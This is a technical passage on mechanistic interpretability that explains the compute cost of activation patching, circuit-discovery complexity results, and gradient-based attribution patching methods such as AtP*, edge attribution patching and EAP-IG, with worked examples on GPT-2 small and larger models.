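One response to all this would be to treat interaction as contamination and remove it, which means ranking by denoising alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against this, since denoising has failures of its own, and argue that the interaction is worth reporting as a result. It costs one more sweep, because it is just the difference between the two effects. In the IOI circuit, it separates the heads into recognisable groups:

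- A negative interaction and a noising effect below the denoising effect suggest that other components compensate for the head. Name movers and most of the backup heads that resemble them fit this description.
- A positive interaction and a denoising effect near zero suggest that the head works only in the right surroundings, as the induction, duplicate token and previous token heads do.
- A positive interaction and a negative denoising effect suggest a harmful head that matters less in clean surroundings, as with the negative name movers.

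A single number for each head doesn't show what the head interacts with, so researchers have to patch heads in pairs to find out. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, but removing an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads less useful and the negative name movers less harmful. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, for example, the effect of negative name mover 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62.

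The groups are also unusually easy to recognise here because Wang and colleagues had already established the heads' roles by other means, including disabling whole groups. In a model whose functions are spread across many components, each interaction could mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues present measuring interactions as a way to decide which sets to patch together, not as a substitute for patching them. Measuring interactions also takes many prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than its average, so a handful of pairs could easily give the wrong sign.

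## Why exact patching costs one run per component

To measure the effects of N components on one prompt pair, a researcher needs N patched runs, plus two ordinary runs that supply the saved activations and the unpatched metric values. For P prompt pairs, the number of forward passes is

P × (N + 2)

Noising and denoising use the same two unpatched runs, so measuring both effects for N components on P prompt pairs takes P × (2N + 2) passes. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is 146 passes per pair for noising or denoising alone and 290 for both.

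Kramár and colleagues point out that averaging over prompt pairs can multiply the number of runs by a large factor. The error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of pairs. If an effect's standard deviation equals its average, estimating the average to within about 10% takes 100 pairs, and to within 1% takes 10,000. Under denoising, the standard deviation is larger than the average for most heads in the IOI circuit.

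### Why one run can't measure two effects

A patched run shows what the model does in one altered state. A researcher can calculate several metrics from it, such as the logit difference and the KL divergence, with almost no extra computation, but they all describe that state. Patching a different component creates a different state, so measuring its effect requires another run.

Patching heads together doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to find each head's effect. If patching two heads together lowers the logit difference by 2, their separate effects could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1. Even if effects always added up exactly, each joint patch would give one equation, and finding N unknown effects takes N independent equations and therefore N runs. If the heads interact, their separate effects don't have to add up to 2, so no number of joint patches is guaranteed to reveal them.

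Avoiding the N runs therefore requires an assumption about the model, and the researcher no longer measures each effect exactly. If the metric responds almost linearly to small changes, the researcher can use a gradient to estimate every effect at once. The researcher can also use group tests to rule out many components together if most effects are close to zero.

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) give an example of how much joint and separate effects can differ. They looked for the layers where OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters store an instruction, such as to say whether an animal can fly. They saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token, replaced the instruction with a filler token, and patched the saved stream into the filler's position at one layer or at two layers together. For every model and task, they report joint effects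 larger than the sum of the separate effects. In a 1-billion-parameter model, one of the best pairs for the flying question was layers 3 and 7, although neither layer did nearly as well alone.

The patch at layer 7 overwrites whatever the patch at layer 3 left at the filler's position, so any extra effect of the layer 3 patch must pass through later positions that read from the filler between the two layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern with the answer's logit as with their other metric, one divided by the rank of the right answer. The rank metric alone could exaggerate the result, because moving from rank 2 to rank 1 counts ten times as much as moving from rank 20 to rank 10. A sweep over single layers would have underestimated the importance of both layers, but testing every pair takes much longer, because a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs.

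### What batching and reuse save

Patched runs are independent, so a researcher can do them in parallel. A hundred GPUs finish a sweep in about a hundredth of the time one GPU takes, but use the same number of GPU-hours.

Batching can reduce the GPU-hours as well, up to a point. In each forward pass, the GPU fetches all the model's weights from memory, and for one short prompt this takes longer than the arithmetic. The researcher can put many copies of the prompt in one batch and patch a different component in each copy, so the GPU fetches the weights once for all of them. Patching each head of GPT-2 small separately takes 144 copies of the 14-token prompt about Mary and John, or 2,016 tokens, which fit easily in one batch. Once the batch is large enough that the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, doubling the batch roughly doubles the time.

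The researcher can also skip the layers before the patch, because they compute the same values as in the unpatched run. To do this, the researcher saves the residual stream at every layer and restarts from the layer that contains the component. In a model with L layers of equal size, a sweep then runs (L + 1)/2 layers per component on average. For GPT-2 small, this is 6.5 of 12 layers, or 54% of the full computation. Edge sweeps save more, because later components have more incoming edges and the final run can restart at the receiver. In GPT-2 small, patching an edge into a head takes about 36% of the full computation on average.

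Considering token positions reduces the computation in a similar way. Only the last five positions matter for the prompts about Mary and John, which cuts the 2,016 combinations of head and position to 720. In the last layer, only the output at the final position can affect the next-word prediction, which removes another 48 and leaves 672. Each remaining run only has to recompute the positions from the patch onwards.

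All of these are one-off reductions in computation, so the number of runs still grows roughly linearly with the number of components.

The computation needed for a sweep grows faster than the size of the model, because a larger model has more components and each run requires more arithmetic. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, 36 times as many heads and 71 times as many neurons. The arithmetic for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For prompts of the same length, a sweep over heads therefore takes about 20,000 times as much computation in Chinchilla as in GPT-2 small, and a sweep over neurons takes about 40,000 times as much.

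### Counting what there is to patch

The number of runs depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list this choice as one of three steps in the usual search for a circuit. A researcher can even treat a head's query, key and value as separate nodes. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, so treating every neuron as a separate component gives 36,864 components to patch.

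Conmy and colleagues describe GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,000 edges. The exact number follows from counting what each component can read. A head in layer l, counting from 0, reads the starting vector, 12l earlier heads and l earlier MLP layers, which makes 1 + 13l sources. Each head has three inputs, for its query, key and value, and each layer has 12 heads. An MLP layer has one input but also reads the 12 heads of its own layer, so it has 13 + 13l sources. The logits read everything. Summing over the 12 layers gives

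edges into heads = 3 × 12 × (1 + 14 + 27 + … + 144) = 36 × 870 = 31,320

edges into MLP layers = 13 + 26 + 39 + … + 156 = 1,014

edges into the logits = 1 + 12 × 13 = 157

total = 32,491

If each head had a single input, the total number of edges would be 11,611. Almost all the edges run into heads, and their number grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divides each head into query, key, value and output nodes and counts more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model.

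There are far more paths than components. Suppose p paths lead from the input to the residual stream at the start of a layer. Each path can skip the layer's 12 heads or pass through any one of them, which gives 13p paths. Each of those can then skip the MLP layer or pass through it, which gives 26p. Every layer multiplies the number of paths by 26, so 12 layers give 26¹², or about 10¹⁷ paths, even without separating token positions or the three inputs of each head. Testing them all at a billion paths a second would take three years.

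| What the researcher patches in GPT-2 small | Patched runs per prompt pair |
|---|---|
| Heads | 144 |
| Heads at each of 14 positions | 2,016 |
| Pairs of heads | 10,296 |
| Edges | 32,491 |
| Neurons | 36,864 |
| Neurons at each of 14 positions | 516,096 |
| Paths | about 10¹⁷ |
| Sets of heads | 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Larger models have too many neurons to patch one at a time. Kramár and colleagues give a figure of 2.7 billion neuron nodes for Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The model has 80 layers with 32,768 neurons each, so counting each neuron at each token position as a separate node gives 80 × 32,768 × 1,024 = 2,684,354,560 nodes, which matches their figure.

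### How long a sweep takes

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so a prompt of 100 tokens needs about 1.6 trillion. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take 4 milliseconds. With 1,000 prompt pairs, each patched component then costs 4 seconds of GPU time:

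| What the researcher patches | Number | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1,024 | 1.1 hours |
| Heads at 100 positions | 102,400 | 4.7 days |
| Neurons | 458,752 | 21 days |
| Pairs of heads | 523,776 | 24 days |
| Edges | 1,592,881 | 74 days |
| Neurons at 100 positions | 45,875,200 | about 2,100 days |

The edge count is for a model in which every head has its own keys and values. If groups of four heads share them, there are about half as many edges. The times are for full batches, with no reuse of computation from earlier layers or positions. With both kinds of reuse, the time in the last row would fall to roughly 500 GPU-days.

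A sweep over heads is therefore practical, even when repeated with several corrupted prompts and in both directions. A sweep over neurons is possible but slow. Using 10 prompt pairs instead of 1,000 would cut the neuron sweep to five hours, but the errors would be ten times as large. Sweeps become impractical when the researcher patches fine units at each position separately, or also tests edges and sets. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the sweep over heads costs a little over $2 and the sweep over neurons at 100 positions costs about $100,000, for a single behaviour in a model that is small by current standards.

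Under the same assumptions, one pass through Chinchilla over 1,024 tokens takes 0.36 seconds, so patching its 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a single prompt pair would take about 30 GPU-years.

### What researchers have patched in practice

Recent exact sweeps of larger models mostly patch coarse units such as whole heads and MLP layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how a model chooses among tools such as a weather service and a calculator. They replaced the output of each head and MLP layer, one at a time, with its output on a request for a different tool, and measured the change in the score of the original tool's first token. They patched 272 heads and 34 MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B, and 1,152 heads and 36 MLP layers in Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B. Patching every component once for each of 10 tool pairs takes 14,940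 runs, or about a minute at 4 milliseconds per run.

In Gemma, two heads in the middle layers had the largest effects, and the five strongest heads accounted for 22% of the summed effects of all heads. In Qwen, the five strongest accounted for only 6%. Summing individual effects ignores interactions between heads, but effects spread as widely as Qwen's suggest that researchers would have to examine many components to explain most of the behaviour. Ten pairs is also a small sample for estimating small effects. Wu and colleagues present the heads and layers they found as carriers of the preference, not as a complete circuit.

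With a large sample, even a coarse sweep can take many runs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways, such as replacing words with synonyms or reversing directions. One model generates movements in a 32-layer module, so patching each layer exactly for every step and every change would take up to 1.6 million runs, even without patching positions separately. Wulff and Cangelosi used gradients to choose layers, then checked those layers with exact patching. They also note that dividing a model into learned features produces vastly more nodes, which makes patching each one impractical.

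*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examines how Chinchilla, the largest model in these studies, picks the right letter in multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. A smaller model wouldn't have worked, because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version did so 68% of the time.

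Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, so a full sweep would patch 5,200 components. Researchers narrowed the search by running the model once on each of 128 prompts, without patching, and reading off every component's direct contribution to the logits. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) made up 80% of the positive contributions. They patched only these 45, first one at a time, which took less than 1% of the runs in a full sweep, and then all together.

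The joint patch recovered most of the model's performance. This is strong evidence that these components write the answer, but it doesn't show how the model computed which option was right.

The single patches gave less consistent results. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, and almost all 45 had a negative total effect on prompts where the right answer was B. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for either finding and decided not to use the total effects to shorten the list. One head in layer 24 had a small direct contribution but a large total effect.

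The researchers traced this effect by path patching. The head in layer 24 passes information about the correct answer to later "letter heads", which use it to attend to the right letter. To find other heads that do the same, the researchers patched the edges from earlier components to the letter heads and measured the change in the letter heads' attention. This takes little compute because it requires recomputing only the receiving head's attention, not the layers after it.

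The head in layer 24 made the original list only because it had some direct effect, so the shortcut could have missed similar heads. The researchers could search backwards from the letter heads, but they left open how the earlier parts of the model select the right answer. They also treated each MLP layer as one component, though they suggested that neurons or groups of neurons would be better units.

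### The smallest circuit is harder to find

A full sweep gives every component a score, but it doesn't identify the smallest set that produces the behaviour. Because components interact, the best set of ten heads may not be the ten with the highest scores. Checking every set is infeasible, so it matters whether a faster method can always find the best one.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that this is very unlikely. The version of the problem closest to activation patching starts with a network made only of MLP layers, an input y that produces the behaviour, a collection of other inputs and a size limit k. The task is to find at most k neurons that, when held at their values from the run on y, preserve the network's output on y even if all other neurons take their values from the run on another input.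 This must hold for every input in the collection. In ordinary patching terms, the task is to find a small set of neurons whose joint denoising fully restores the behaviour.

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless the long-standing conjecture that P and NP are different is false. A single-component sweep is far more tractable because the number of runs is proportional to the number of components, though it can still take years of GPU time.

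Trying every set of 10 neurons in GPT-2 small would take about 10³⁹ tests. Some NP-hard problems have algorithms whose running time grows explosively only with the size of the solution, so finding a small solution can remain practical even when the input is large. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for finding small circuits, and that making the network shallow doesn't help. They also rule out efficient algorithms that guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within any chosen percentage of it.

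Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a weaker goal that is easy to reach. Adolfi and colleagues call a patched circuit quasi-minimal if it restores the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. Patching every neuron restores the behaviour trivially, and patching none leaves it absent. So if we remove neurons from the patch one at a time, in any order, some removal must break the behaviour. A binary search finds such a removal among the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small in at most 16 tests. But the resulting circuit could contain thousands of neurons that it doesn't need.

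Adolfi and colleagues use this distinction to explain the mixed results of practical search methods. The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one if the damage is small. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why some circuits reproduce the behaviour on the test prompts but still contain unnecessary parts.

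Backup components lead to a similar problem. To show that a behaviour survives the removal of any k components from a group, a researcher has to rule out every damaging combination, which is intractable in general. If the group is small, the researcher can try all its subsets. Four backup heads have 16 subsets, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million. The rest of the model affects only how much compute each test takes.

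These proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks could have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They proved the results for MLP networks, in some cases with inputs and outputs restricted to 0 and 1. Transformers contain MLP layers, so the results are most relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in them, and less relevant to searches among a few hundred attention heads. The proofs also require the patched network to reproduce the output exactly. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether accepting a small loss in the logit difference, as most researchers do, would make the problem easier.

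Sun scores each edge by how much performance changes when that edge alone is patched, which avoids searching for a discrete circuit. The number of runs then grows linearly with the number of edges rather than exponentially, but the scores don't show which edges substitute for each other. To compare how Gemma-2-2B adds numbers of different lengths, Sun divides addition into 64 subtasks and scores the edges separately for each. Patching all 79,000 edges exactly would still take more than 5 million runs, even with only one prompt pair per subtask.

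## Estimating all effects from one gradient

Attribution patching predicts the results of a sweep's N patched runs instead of performing them. It measures how steeply the metric responds to a tiny change in each activation and assumes that the same slope holds all the way to the patched value. Nanda describes the method in *Attribution Patching*, and worked on it with colleagues at Anthropic in early 2022. Other researchers had used similar approximations as early as 2016 to decide which parts of a network to prune.

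### From a patch to a slope

With the prompt fixed, the metric is a function of one component's output. Noising moves that output from its clean value to its corrupted value. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with its tangent at the clean value:

L(clean | do(c ← c(corrupted))) ≈ L(clean) + (c(corrupted) − c(clean)) · g(clean)

Here g(clean) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the component's output, taken in the clean run. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Subtracting both sides from L(clean) gives the estimate:

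noising effect ≈ (c(clean) − c(corrupted)) · g(clean)

Denoising starts from the corrupted run, so its estimate uses the gradient there:

denoising effect ≈ (c(clean) − c(corrupted)) · g(corrupted)

The small network from the earlier sections illustrates the error in this estimate. Its first layer f₀ doubles the input x, the stream is z = f₀(x) + x, and the output is z² + z. On the clean input 1, z is 3 and the slope of the output is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The output of f₀ is 2 on the clean input and 4 on the corrupted one, so the estimated noising effect is (2 − 4) × 7 = −14. The exact effect is 12 − 30 = −18. For denoising, the slope is taken on the corrupted input, where z is 6 and the slope is 13. The estimate is therefore −26, while the exact effect is −22.

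Both estimates have the right sign and roughly the right size, but their difference is 12, while the true interaction is 4. Researchers therefore can't measure interactions simply by subtracting one estimate from the other.

Because the estimate is linear, the estimate for a head at all positions is the sum of its estimates at each position, and the estimate for a whole attention layer is the sum over its heads. Estimates can't be summed across layers, because the gradient for an early head already includes its influence through later heads. Linearity also means that the method can't represent a step that needs two changes at once, such as the AND circuit under denoising. Nanda argues that exact patching of single components fails there too.

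### Why one backward pass is enough

At each layer, the backward pass combines two contributions:

gradient before the layer = gradient after the layer + gradient arriving through the layer

In the small network, the gradient at the output is 1. At z it is 1 from the direct route plus 6 through the squaring layer, which makes 7. At x it is 7 from the direct route plus 2 × 7 through f₀, which makes 21. The backward pass uses the gradient at z to compute the gradient at x, so it produces the gradients for all the intermediate values.

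A component in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the gradient with respect to that output is the gradient of the stream immediately after the addition. All the heads in a layer share the same gradient at a given position, and their estimates differ only because their outputs change differently between the two prompts. For a neuron, the gradient is the dot product of the stream's gradient with the neuron's output weights.

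Attribution patching takes two forward passes, to save the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass on the clean run, regardless of N. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. In GPT-2 XL, patching each of 1,200 heads at each of 100 positions takes 120,000 runs, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda admits that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole heads first and split only the important ones by position.

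The gain is even larger for neurons. Under the earlier assumptions for a model with 8 billion parameters, patching every neuron at 100 positions took about 2,100 GPU-days for 1,000 prompt pairs. The gradient method takes 16 seconds for the same pairs, with four passes per pair at 4 milliseconds each. Multiplying the activations by the gradients adds about 46 million multiplications per pair, which is negligible compared with the trillions of operations in the passes.

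This method needs extra memory because the software has to keep the clean run's intermediate values until the backward pass has used them, as in training, along with the corrupted activations. At two bytes per number, the clean activations, corrupted activations and gradients take about 275 megabytes for the neurons of the 8-billion-parameter model on a 100-token prompt pair, and about 16 gigabytes for the 2.7 billion neuron nodes of Chinchilla on 1,024 tokens. The software can reduce this by multiplying each layer's gradients by the activation differences as soon as they are available and then discarding them.

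Kramár and colleagues define a component's true effect as the absolute value of its average effect over many prompt pairs, but they average the absolute values of the estimates. A component often helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so if the estimates are imprecise, positive and negative ones could cancel almost completely in a signed average and hide a component that matters.

### Edge attribution patching

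The same approximation works for connections. For the edge from a sender u to a receiver v, Nanda suggests imagining a copy of the residual stream just before v, which v reads while everything else reads the original. If g_v is the gradient with respect to this copy,

edge effect ≈ (u(clean) − u(corrupted)) · g_v(clean)

The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver, and both come from the same three passes. In the small network, f₀ has one edge to the output, with a gradient of 1, and one to the squaring layer, with a gradient of 6. The estimated effects are −2 and −12, which add up to the estimate of −14 for f₀ as a whole. The exact effects are −2 and −18 + 2 = −16, so all of the error comes from the edge into the nonlinear layer.

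The remaining work is one dot product for every edge and position. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and a 14-token prompt, this takes about 350 million multiplications, roughly a fifth of those in a forward pass. But the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia 2.8B the dot products take more compute than the gradients and activation differences they combine, even when each MLP layer is a single node. If every neuron is a node, GPT-2 small has more than 600 million edges between neurons in different layers.

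Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned these scores into a search method called edge attribution patching. They estimated the effect of every edge, removed the edges with the smallest estimates and kept the rest as the circuit. They compared the method with automated searches that use exact patching, such as Conmy and colleagues' earlier algorithm, which tests edges one at a time.

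They measured the AUC for recovering a known circuit. As the threshold for keeping an edge falls, the search keeps more of the circuit's edges but also more of the others. The AUC summarises how well the search separates the two groups across thresholds. The gradient method had a higher average AUC over all their tasks than the slower methods.

This comparison is limited by its reference circuits, which researchers had found by hand. The IOI circuit contains no MLP layers and depends on an arbitrary cut-off for its backup heads. A search that correctly found a component missing from it would lose points. The result is good evidence that a ranking needing little compute can reproduce what researchers found with much more effort, but weaker evidence that the ranking is right. Kramár and colleagues compared their estimates with exact patching effects instead, which removes the researchers' judgement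 from the comparison, though they tested nodes rather than edges.

### Where the straight line fails

On IOI in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys and values, and for most layer outputs. They were bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. He suspects that this MLP layer works largely as an extension of the token embeddings. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect points on a straight line between two token embeddings to be meaningful.

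Layer normalisation explains much of the error in gradient estimates for the residual stream. Suppose a stream consists of two numbers, the model divides them by the stream's length, and the metric is the first minus the second. The clean stream (1, 0) gives 1 and the corrupted stream (0, 1) gives −1, so the true effect is 2. The gradient at the clean stream is (0, −1). Its first entry is zero because lengthening a vector that already points along the first axis changes nothing after normalisation. Multiplying the difference between the streams by this gradient gives an estimate of (1, −1) · (0, −1) = 1, half the true effect.

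Treating the length as a constant gives a gradient of (1, −1) and an estimate of exactly 2. Nanda proposes this for large patches. In a geometric analysis, Kramár and colleagues support this approach for clean and corrupted vectors more than 60 degrees apart, but find that it often makes the estimate worse when the vectors are close together, as they are for most single heads and neurons.

Small patches can fail too, if they enter a nonlinear function where it is flat. An attention head's weight on one position is a sigmoid function of that position's score when the other scores stay fixed. Suppose the score is 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupted one, and the metric is the weight itself:

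true effect = sigmoid(6) − sigmoid(−6) = 0.9975 − 0.0025 = 0.995

slope at 6 = 0.9975 × 0.0025 = 0.00247

estimate = (6 − (−6)) × 0.00247 = 0.030

The head has gone from attending almost entirely to this position to ignoring it, but saturation makes the estimate 34 times too small. Switching to denoising doesn't help, because the slope at −6 is the same.

If the clean score is 0 and the corrupted score is 6, the method overestimates the change instead of underestimating it. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the size of the estimated change is 1.5, while the true size is 0.498. Nanda considers overestimates much less harmful, since a researcher can catch them later.

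Kramár and colleagues found that the estimate can also be too small when a neuron's direct and indirect effects mostly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

They looked for signs of cancellation in Pythia 12B by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Of three neurons whose effects the method had badly underestimated, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, as expected if direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

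### AtP\*: two repairs

Kramár and colleagues combined a fix for each problem in a method they call AtP\*. AtP is their abbreviation for plain attribution patching.

The repair for saturation applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax that sets a head's attention weights. Instead of approximating the softmax, they compute it. For a query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys to get the attention weights that the patch would really produce, and use the gradient only from there on:

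effect of a query ≈ sum over positions k of (A_k(clean) − A_k(patched)) × g_k

A_k is the attention weight on position k, and g_k is the gradient of the metric with respect to A_k. In the sigmoid example, g_k is 1 and the estimate equals the true value, 0.995.

Keys are harder because every later position uses each key. Recomputing all the attention weights separately for each replaced key would take work proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But when one score in a softmax changes, all the other weights grow or shrink by the same factor, and that factor is enough to compute the new weights. This reduces the work to the square of the length, the same as ordinary attention. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

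To reduce cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. They call this GradDrop. If e₁ is the estimate without the routes through layer 1, and so on up to layer L, a component's score on one prompt pair is

(|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_L|) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the neuron from the last example is in a model with 12 layers, and its whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 0 + 0.10) / 11 = 0.10. The neuron no longer looks ten times less important than it is, although the score equals the true effect only by coincidence.

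| Method | Forward passes per prompt pair | Backward passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | 2 | 1 |
| Correction for queries and keys | fewer than 2 more | no more |
| GradDrop | no more | L more, or (L + 1)/2 with reuse of shared results |

GradDrop takes the equivalent of at least 18 extra backward passes for the 36 layers of Pythia 12B. The total still doesn't depend on the number of components, but GradDrop needs far more compute than plain AtP.

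Kramár and colleagues ran their tests on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of nodes consisted of every query, key, value and head output at every position, and the other of every neuron at every position. The prompts included a pair asking for the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, a pair in the style of IOI, and two unrelated passages of ordinary text. They also used two larger sets, one with 120 IOI pairs and one with 100 pairs that called for "a" or "an". Their metric was the negative log probability of the right token, which is a slightly harder test than the logit difference because it isn't linear in the logits.

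They judged each method by the total compute needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including both the estimates and the exact patches that confirmed them. AtP needed less compute than exact patching in random order and several methods that patch groups of components, and AtP\* needed even less. Both were only somewhat less effective on the pair of unrelated passages, so their success doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

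Recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention nodes in Pythia 12B on the pair about cities. GradDrop moved the worst-ranked important neurons much closer to their true ranks. It helped less over many prompt pairs, since routes that cancel on one prompt may not cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair, but for a larger set they suggest only the softmax correction for attention nodes and plain AtP for neurons. They also leave GradDrop out when estimating edges, because two routes that cancel usually appear as separate edges.

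These results are for noising. On IOI, AtP\* did notably worse when the exact effects came from denoising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. They evaluated only how well the methods rank components, not how close each estimate is to the true effect.

### Screening, then exact patching

More recent measurements suggest that the estimates can be far off. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared plain attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. It was 15% to 22% on IOI and 42% to 69% on factual recall. Part of this difference may come from the corrupted prompts, because the IOI prompts swapped names while the factual ones replaced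 a word with a random token.

Errors of this size make the estimates a poor substitute for exact effects, but they can still be useful for deciding what to patch. Nanda and Kramár and colleagues both recommend this workflow:

1. Estimate the effect of every component with three passes per prompt pair.
2. Rank the components by the size of the estimate.
3. Patch the top K exactly, one at a time, and keep those whose measured effects are large.

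Kramár and colleagues call the last step verification. In the 8-billion-parameter model with 1,000 prompt pairs, verifying each neuron node takes 4 seconds of GPU time, so verifying the top 1,000 of the 46 million nodes takes a little over an hour.

Verification takes 4 seconds to rule out each false positive, a component with a large estimate but a small true effect. It can't find false negatives, because it never tests components that the estimate ranked below the cutoff. An important neuron ranked 50,000th would turn up only after more than two days of patching, and the results for the top 1,000 would give no sign of it. A better exact test of the shortlist wouldn't help, because the estimate had already left the neuron off.

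In Zhang and Wang's example from IOI in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of the two previous token heads. A researcher who verified only the top 20 estimates would miss it. Those 20 include 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects, so the list as a whole would look convincing.

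AtP\* reduces the number of such omissions but doesn't guarantee that none remain. Zhang and Wang argue that it can't be enough, because most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch rather than from the first nonlinear function it enters. In three model families, the curvature of the metric with respect to an MLP neuron was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is a strong argument against relying on the softmax correction alone, but it applies less clearly to GradDrop, which does change how the gradient passes through later layers. Zhang and Wang didn't test AtP\* because it works with different units. They instead add a second-order term to the estimate.

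Screening heads and then verifying them with exact patching also misses the heads that exact patching misses. Nanda noticed that attribution patching tends to flag heads whose loss backup heads would compensate for. The backup heads respond nonlinearly, so a linear approximation taken at one end of the patch misses the compensation. Verification with exact patching would discard the flagged heads as false positives, even though they take part in the behaviour.

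## Detecting and correcting errors in the gradient estimate

Researchers have tried four ways to reduce the error in attribution patching's linear estimate. They average the gradient over several points, replace it with a coefficient from fixed rules, add a curvature term, or patch some components exactly and use the errors they find to correct the estimates for the rest.

We can compare most of these using a simple metric, M(a) = a², with a = 2 on the clean prompt and a = 1 on the corrupted one. The exact noising effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope at the clean value is 4, so attribution patching estimates the effect as (2 − 1) × 4 = 4.

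### Averaging gradients between the two inputs

As a goes from 2 to 1, the slope of a² falls steadily from 4 to 2. Multiplying the change in a by the average slope, 3, gives the exact effect. This method, called integrated gradients, works for any smooth metric if the steps are small enough. It also handles saturation. When the attention score fell from 6 to −6, the slope at the clean end gave an estimate of 0.030, but the true effect was 0.995. Using the average of the slopes at −4.8, −2.4, 0, 2.4 and 4.8 gives an estimate of 1.005, because the middle points lie where the sigmoid is steep.

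Doing this separately for each component would defeat the purpose, since each would need several forward and backward passes, and exact patching needs only one forward pass. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, move the whole input at once instead. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients:

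input k = corrupted embeddings + (k/m) × (clean embeddings − corrupted embeddings)

edge effect ≈ (u(clean) − u(corrupted)) · (average of g_v over inputs 1 to m)

Here u is the sender's output and g_v is the gradient at the receiver's input, as in plain edge attribution patching. Computing the activation difference takes two forward passes, and each step adds one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges. In timings by Zhang and Wang, EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds to score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples, while the plain version took 1.6 seconds.

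Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than plain EAP, even though both recovered most of the components in the reference circuits. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, a 2026 paper on editing a model's knowledge, uses EAP-IG to locate the relevant circuit because saturated gradients can cause important intermediate components to be missed.

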